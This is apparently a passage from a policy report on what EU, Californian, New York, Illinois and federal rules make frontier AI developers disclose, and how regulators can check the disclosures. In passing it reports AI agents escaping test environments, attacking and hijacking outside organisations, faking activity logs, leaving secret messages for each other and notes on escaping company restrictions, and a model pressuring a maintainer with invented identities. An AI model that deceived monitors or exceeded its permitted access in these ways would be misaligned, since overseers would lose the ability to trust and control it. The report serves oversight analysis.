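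The model report is the most useful document under the Code for estimating risk. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, but may send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The report covers the model's risks, evaluation results and safeguards. Under Measure 7.1, it must also describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

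That last item is close to what Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose about internal use. The Commission could learn from it that a model writes training code or checks the safety of its successor. But the measure requires only a description, so developers don't have to report quantities such as the share of inference used for internal work. Two companies could truthfully submit the same sentence even if one used its model a hundred times as much for that work.

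Signatories must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more inference compute. Kwon and Casper point out that the developer decides what is material. A company that keeps fine-tuning an internal model could regard each step as too small to report, even when the steps add up to a large change.

Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

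Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. These five and Amazon signed all three chapters in 2025. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as the trade news site PPC Land reported at the time, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

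A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act, but it must show the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way. OpenAI, which signed, may therefore send the Commission a standard model report while Meta, which didn't, sends something quite different, which would make the two harder to compare.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

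The Act gives no number of days for general-purpose models, but the Code does. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from the company's systems | 5 days |
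| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

These deadlines shorten only the time between detection and disclosure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government after recording the breach. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commission within five days. But the deadline would not have covered the weeks before detection, so a company that monitors its models poorly can meet every deadline and still report a breach long after it happened.

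Companies also don't always report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has acknowledged one missing report from OpenAI, about an incident in May in which its models got out of their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied then, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. One missing report isn't enough to calculate a disclosure rate, but it means an estimator can't assume the Commission's records are complete.

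### Models used only inside the company

It isn't clear whether these duties cover a model that a company uses but doesn't sell. The Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software around it. A company can "put into service" a system "for own use", which seems to describe internal deployment well. But the duties on general-purpose models begin when the company places the model on the market.

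Kwon and Casper think another recital, Recital 97, closes this gap. Under it, if a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Companies usually connect their internal models to tools, code and other infrastructure, which makes the models part of a system. On this reading, the Act covers most internally deployed models.

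Under the same recital, though, the duties should not apply to a model that the company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the guidelines, likewise treats internal use as placing the model on the market only if the use is essential in this sense or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that sells software written mostly by an internal model would have trouble arguing that the model wasn't essential. It would have a better argument for a model that only plans experiments for products that don't exist yet, though this use may matter more for catastrophic risk.

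Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to "the relevant obligations". This supports the wider reading but does not specify which obligations are relevant to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Recitals also help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The Act also defines "putting into service" as use in the EU, so a model that only employees in California use might not qualify.

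The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this includes only work before any deployment, even internal deployment, so it wouldn't cover a model that already does useful work for the company. The other covers AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. They would apply it to a model that researchers train to study a safety problem, for example, but not to one that speeds up commercial product development. No court has tested either interpretation, and it's unclear whether the first exemption would cover a model that helps to build its successor, since that is both useful work and development.

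Even if an internal model is covered, the Commission may learn little about it. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires a model report when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission would therefore receive mainly reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. This is in tension with their own reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe a model report as well.

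The Commission has given several answers, and they aren't quite the same:

- It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".
- Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, whom The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes, said the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.
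- An official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The first answer implies that a developer has duties long before anything goes wrong. Under the other two, the Commission acts on a model in testing only after the model has caused trouble outside the company. The answers are compatible if the first is about models that the company later sells. In that case, the Commission may never learn of a model that stays inside the company and causes no visible harm.

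Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, reject even the narrower claim. They argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development at all. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's origin as product legislation, which centers on the moment a product enters the market. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

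### Confidentiality

The Commission keeps most of what it learns confidential. *Article 78*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. The end of the article allows them to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it secret. American and European officials could compare what a developer has told each of them if they had such an agreement.

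A post on Oxford Law Blogs criticises Article 78 for letting companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators, and warns that the Act could become a framework of "symbolic compliance". Article 78's wording only partly supports this criticism. It restricts what officials may do with information they have obtained, but doesn't entitle a company to refuse them information. A company may still raise trade secrets to delay or narrow its answers. But Article 78 mostly affects the public, which can't see the reports or check the conclusions the Commission draws from them.

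### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information under Article 91 of the Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents providers in the EU and he quotes the title of the requests.

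Mondaq reports that the Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content. Arab 48 instead reports that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell how many frontier developers had to answer the safety questions.

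In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The August requests covered the same three subjects, so Virkkunen may have been referring to those rather than to new ones. No fine or order to withdraw a model has become public.

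The Commission is also trying to depend less on what developers tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from downstream companies. A whistleblower could tell the Office about an internal model that the developer had never mentioned.

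The AI Office's capacity is limited, though. It has around 125 staff for all of its work, according to the New Indian Express. The EU waited months for access to test Anthropic's Mythos, which was already among the most capable models in the world, because of American export controls. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The table below sets out what each group receives under the Act and, for companies that have signed its safety chapter, the Code.

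| Input | Commission | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model | Notification within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will; full documentation on request | Architecture and parameters when they integrate the model, but no compute figure | No figure; the model's name once the Commission publishes its list |
| Total compute | No regular report | Nothing | Nothing |
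| Internal deployments | Description of a model's use in developing others, by the time it goes on the market; disputed for models that never do | Nothing | Possibly part of a published summary, after release |
| Unreleased models | Notification before release if the company plans to sell the model in the EU; otherwise disputed | Nothing until release | Nothing until release, unless the model appears on the list |
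| Serious incidents | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement; "without undue delay" for companies outside the Code | Nothing | Nothing |

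## What California, New York and Illinois make developers disclose

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but three states have passed laws for frontier developers. California's was the first and is the only one whose main duties already apply. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while officials check their claims.

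### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply to it long before it has a finished model. Unlike in the EU, the company doesn't have to notify anyone, so California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, has to work out which companies must file them.

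SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Google's is included for Google DeepMind. Companies that sell nothing could escape these duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. If it trained a model above the law's compute threshold, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. It also wouldn't face a fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident, because the law fines only large developers.

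California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that the law covers a company or model. Outsiders often can't at present, because their estimates of a closed model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The problem will grow if analysts' forecasts are right. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2026, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

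### What developers must publish or report

The law creates two public documents and two kinds of confidential report:

| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released |
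| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

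SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute, list the models they use internally, or name their unreleased models. The law uses compute only as the threshold that decides who is covered. If a company confirms that SB 53 applies to a model, outsiders learn only that its training took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If one developer's model took $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and another's took $1.8 \times 10^{27}$, outsiders would learn that both exceeded the threshold, but not that the second accounted for 90% of their combined training compute.

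The transparency report mostly contains information that customers already know. It must give the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and use restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators participated. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

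A developer must produce this report only when it deploys a model, and SB 53 defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A release to a few selected customers would count, but giving the model to an outside evaluator would not. The report therefore doesn't help outsiders find a model that only the company's staff use.

The safety framework does have to cover internal use. The developer must describe how it assesses the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft. But the developer can describe these procedures without mentioning any particular model.

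Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. CalMatters (2025) reports that the researcher Rishi Bommasani hoped it would add some transparency. Even if a developer stated how many tokens it used, outsiders would still need the parameter count to estimate training FLOP.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The confidential summaries come closer than any other part of SB 53 to revealing internal deployments. They are due every three months by default, which nearly matches the 90 days that Charnock and colleagues recommend. But a large developer only has to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It doesn't have to state how many models it uses, what they do, how much of its compute they take or when it began using them.

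The word "any" may also leave a gap, because a developer that hasn't assessed a model arguably has nothing to summarise. It would still have to follow its own framework, which must cover risks from internal use, so skipping every assessment could put it in breach. But a developer with a vague framework can more easily decide that a particular model doesn't need an assessment.

A developer can also replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The law doesn't require the office's approval. If one company reports every three months and another every year, the office could learn about the first company's new model nine months before it learns about the second's.

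More generally, the documents may be hard to compare because SB 53 sets no particular standards for the framework or transparency reports, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, even though the legislature declares in the bill's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies choose their safety measures, but a weaker one against asking them all for the same few numbers, such as training FLOP, which would stay meaningful even if safety methods changed.

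The fines are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute every 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone wouldn't deter a company that considered its compute or internal models valuable secrets.

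### What counts as a critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it satisfies any one of four clauses. Two clauses require death or bodily injury. A third depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The fourth clause, on deception, is the only one that can cover an event that has harmed nobody.

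The table applies each clause to the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal:

| Clause | Physical injury required? | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters) "that results in death or bodily injury" | Yes | Not met: no known injury | Not met: no known injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, if property damage is above $1 billion | Not met: no sign of harm on that scale | Not met: no sign of harm on that scale |
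| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes | Not met: no known injury | Not met: no known injury |
| "Deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | No | Disputable | Probably not met |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, so it would be odd to conclude that such a risk had materialised when the harm was far below the law's figures. But the clause on catastrophic harm doesn't state outright that the harm must reach those figures. A lawyer could still argue that any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack counts, because such an attack is one of the dangers the law lists.

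The deception clause is much harder to apply to Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes METR's findings that OpenAI's agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique and could interfere with monitoring. But the clause has two further conditions, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about both.

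One condition is that the deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception applies. Mission Local's summary of the law supports this argument because it describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, but the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and nothing suggests that it was trying to get the agents to falsify their logs. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, the exception wouldn't apply.

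The other condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 doesn't specify the baseline for that increase or how large it must be. It could be relevant that about 700 agents joined an attack on another company while some of the evidence was false. But the agents were apparently trying to obtain answers to a test, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

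State officials have decided that the attack wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The evidence of fake logs became public on 26 August, in METR's report, though Snow's office may already have known more than the public did. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception clause wouldn't apply to this one.

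Others seem to accept that the law is too narrow. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if Newsom hadn't vetoed it. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, wants to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. Wiener, unlike OpenAI, has no interest in the view that current law didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the attack and could still reach a different conclusion from Snow's.

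The Medicare breach fits the deception clause less well, because the clause covers only deception of the developer, and the agent apparently got into the portal without deceiving OpenAI. The portal was Australian, but that doesn't matter because SB 53 doesn't limit incidents to California. The clause also wouldn't cover Mythos 5's use of invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, who wasn't the developer. The internal OpenAI model that reportedly left notes on how agents could escape the company's restrictions fits better, but it's unclear whether the notes were deceptive or showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

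SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that also includes property damage from stolen weights. That definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects, and doesn't add to what a company must report.

The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, so a break-in could count as a serious incident under the Code but not as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the cases at Anthropic and Meta either, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. If this is right, all these companies could truthfully have reported no critical safety incidents by September 2026. The formula for a share would then give zero divided by zero, even though outsiders knew of several serious failures.

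### What happens to the reports

A developer's incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was connected with internal use of a frontier model. The last item usefully separates failures of internal models from failures of products. But the report doesn't have to include the model's name or version, so the office may not learn whether two reports concern the same model.

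The office must review every incident report from a developer, and it may review reports from the public. California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request government documents, but it doesn't apply to these incident reports or to the summaries of risk from internal use. The office and the attorney general may send incident reports to state legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute doesn't require it. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters reported before the law took effect that the reports would go to legislators and the governor, perhaps with trade secrets removed.

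The summaries of internal risk are even more confidential. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the provision on sharing incident reports with legislators doesn't mention them. A regulator in another state or country would probably have to get the same information from the developer.

Developers can redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This description at least lets an estimator distinguish a company that removed its benchmark results from one that never mentioned any.

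The public is most likely to learn about incident reports from an annual report that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027. The statute limits the report to "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

This means no one can calculate a single developer's share from the report alone. If the office stated that it had reviewed eight incidents, any one company could account for all of them or none. The report might still help someone with other evidence. If a company had publicly acknowledged two of the eight incidents, its share would be at least 2 ÷ 8 = 25%, but an outsider would need the company to confirm that the office had counted those two.

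When there are few incidents, it is also hard for the office to describe them in detail without revealing which company was involved. If the office reviewed one incident and stated that it involved an internal model and a stolen password, anyone who had followed the news might identify the company. The office may therefore give only totals, in which case outsiders couldn't tell whether an incident was a falsified log or a mass poisoning. The annual report covers only incidents, and SB 53 doesn't require the office to publish even an anonymous count of the internal-risk summaries.

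As of December 2026, the public knows almost nothing about what developers have filed. The State of California's register of agency reports lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027, and as of August it showed none as filed. The register has a column for web links, so the public will probably be able to read the report. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent about four internal-risk summaries by the end of 2026, but no official count appears to be public. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

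Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents, but they leave open how the state sorts and prioritises it. One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers is now at OpenAI, so both the state and the companies have people who know the arguments well.

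### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that it originally differed from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. The governor had negotiated an amendment as a condition of signing, and this amendment brought the act close to SB 53 when it became law in March 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), both laws at their core require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to state officials.

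Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law has the same thresholds as California's, $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in revenue, and is the first state law to require an annual independent audit. Most of its duties don't begin until 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
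|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | Apparently 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration or ownership statement | No | Apparently yes | Yes, yearly from January 2027 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Public figure for compute | No | Apparently no | Apparently no |
| Public list of internal or unreleased models | No | Apparently no | Apparently no |

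The shorter deadlines would bring in reports of qualifying incidents much sooner. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest under California's deadline, or by 15 August under a 72-hour one. But if New York and Illinois define incidents as narrowly as California does, developers still won't have to report break-ins that hurt nobody.

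Registration could help an estimator decide which developers to count. In Illinois, a developer's annual statement covers its corporate identity, ownership and contact details. These facts don't measure risk, but they would give officials a list of the companies that say they are covered and show which ones belong to the same group. California has no such list. An estimator who knew only the famous companies could use one to see whose figures were missing from the denominator.

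The Illinois audits will examine whether a company follows its own safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. An auditor may well see facts about internal models that no published document contains. But knowing whether a company follows its framework helps more in judging its risk per unit of compute than in judging how much compute it uses. Passing an audit will also mean different things for companies with different frameworks.

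According to Mondaq, all three laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. In principle this includes Chinese companies, which would make the state's information more complete than Epoch AI's estimates for five American developers. But a foreign company with no office in the state might not send it confidential reports.

More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. If new laws copy this model, they will produce more descriptions of how companies manage risk, but not necessarily any of the quantities in the formula for a risk share.

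### Federal law

No federal disclosure law is aimed at frontier developers, but general laws cover some cases. CNA explains that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

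These rules depend on financial loss, personal data or deception of consumers, but an AI incident can be alarming without involving any of them. Alphabet is so large that a break-in by one of Google's models might not matter to its investors, even if it revealed a serious failure of control. An internal model that tampered with safety research might not trigger any of these laws.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws through pre-emption, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for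 comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. Neither measure is an act of Congress, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can override state law this way. As of early December, Congress hadn't overridden the three frontier laws, and California's duties remained in force.

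The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means enacted after the federal act, SB 53 might survive as it is, but California could no longer adopt OpenAI's proposal to widen the law's definition of an incident. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, told the same panel that those companies need a consistent national standard.

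A national standard could also help estimators, because every developer would have to give the same facts to the same office. The benefit would depend on which facts the law required. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, from June, would have given oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft's requirements to publish a safety framework and risk assessment results, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely followed the three state laws. A similar federal act would probably have the same gaps on compute and unreleased models.

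Trahan has been rewriting the bill since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement. The disclosure requirement could make developers reveal how much of their research is done by AI. Only Anthropic has published that kind of information in any detail. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and the new Congress doesn't meet until January.

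Federal oversight of frontier developers is largely voluntary for now. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam gives the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as an example and notes that no proposal in Congress for mandatory audits or incident reports has become law.

If Congress passes a federal standard, California could end up with less information than it receives today. All three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, even if that rule doesn't require any report to California. Developers who chose this option could send their incident reports only to the federal government. Unless federal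 officials shared those reports, the incidents could be missing from California's annual report, and a fall in the state's total might only reflect companies reporting elsewhere.

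## How disclosed facts can be checked

Officials in California or Brussels can catch a false or careless figure only if they have something to compare it with. The best comparison is a record that the developer did not produce, such as a supplier's invoice. Officials can also use the developer's own past statements. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure gives outsiders a record to check later claims against. If a company says in March that experts review 90% of the changes to its training process, and says in June that they have never reviewed more than half, one of the statements must be wrong. But this check would miss a wrong number that the company repeats every time, so outsiders also need records from other sources.

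### Who else holds a record

A developer's suppliers hold records of its compute. Cloud companies bill it for the chips it rents, chip makers know whom they have sold to, and power companies meter the electricity. Epoch AI's estimates rely on the small part of this information that is public. An official who could read the cloud companies' invoices would know OpenAI's compute far more precisely than anyone can from a rounded power figure.

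These records have gaps. Nvidia may know how many chips it sold to Oracle without knowing which of Oracle's customers use them. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, and the site's electricity bill doesn't show how the two companies divide the chips. Google owns most of the chips it uses, so an official couldn't check those chips against a cloud company's invoices.

Suppliers' records are also much better for checking a company's total compute than for checking a single training run. Suppose a developer rents 114,000 H100s for a year, which is about a billion chip-hours, and reports a final training run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about $1.42 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP an hour, so the run would take

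$$\frac{2 \times 10^{26}}{1.42 \times 10^{18}} \approx 140 \text{ million chip-hours.}$$

The reported run accounts for 14% of the chip-hours the developer rented, so the invoice is consistent with the report. But it would be equally consistent with a run three times as large, because it doesn't show whether the other 860 million chip-hours went to customers, experiments or more training. The invoice would expose a developer that wildly overstated its run, but a developer near a legal threshold has more reason to understate it. If the developer understated its total compute, anyone with the invoice would see the discrepancy.

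Disclosed incidents should be checkable against the victims' records, but victims often have none. By the time Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed. Victims can therefore do more to confirm the details of a known incident than to reveal an unknown one. Developers' own logs are more complete but hard to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of the four cases took place in January and that Anthropic didn't find it until August.

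No supplier or customer holds a comparable record of internal deployments and unreleased models, so outsiders have to rely on people who have been inside the company as staff or evaluators.

### What evaluators have seen

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give evaluators access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence an assessment's scope and timing, and whether its results become public. METR is a partial exception to this secrecy because it describes its access terms in its reports.

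METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For the first review, published that October (METR, 2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of its internal review of the report. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

The next review, in March 2026, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions of its own accord. METR again saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR (2026) assessed these redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers who trust METR can therefore learn whether a redaction was reasonable without seeing the removed text.

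Anthropic could still revise its report after METR had commented. METR (2026) received one version on 11 February and another on 3 March. It published reviews of both and advised readers to use the review of the first version. If METR had published only the later review, the public might never have learned what was wrong with the first version.

With access to the underlying data, METR (2026) found in its May review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, a mistake that someone with only the published summary could hardly have noticed. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. It still agreed with that rating, partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. In March, METR had also said that it would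 be less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator has no such experience to draw on when judging a model that only the developer uses.

A more basic limit of these reviews is that METR worked mainly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. It could check whether the public report matched them, but it had few independent ways to find out whether Anthropic had left something out.

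Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a wider exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to facts about how they used them. This would be more useful for estimating risk shares than a deeper look at one company, which could supply only a numerator. But SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers did not take part, although the headline conclusion is about AI companies in general. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

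The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much shorter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that METR took no payment. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI investigated the attack.

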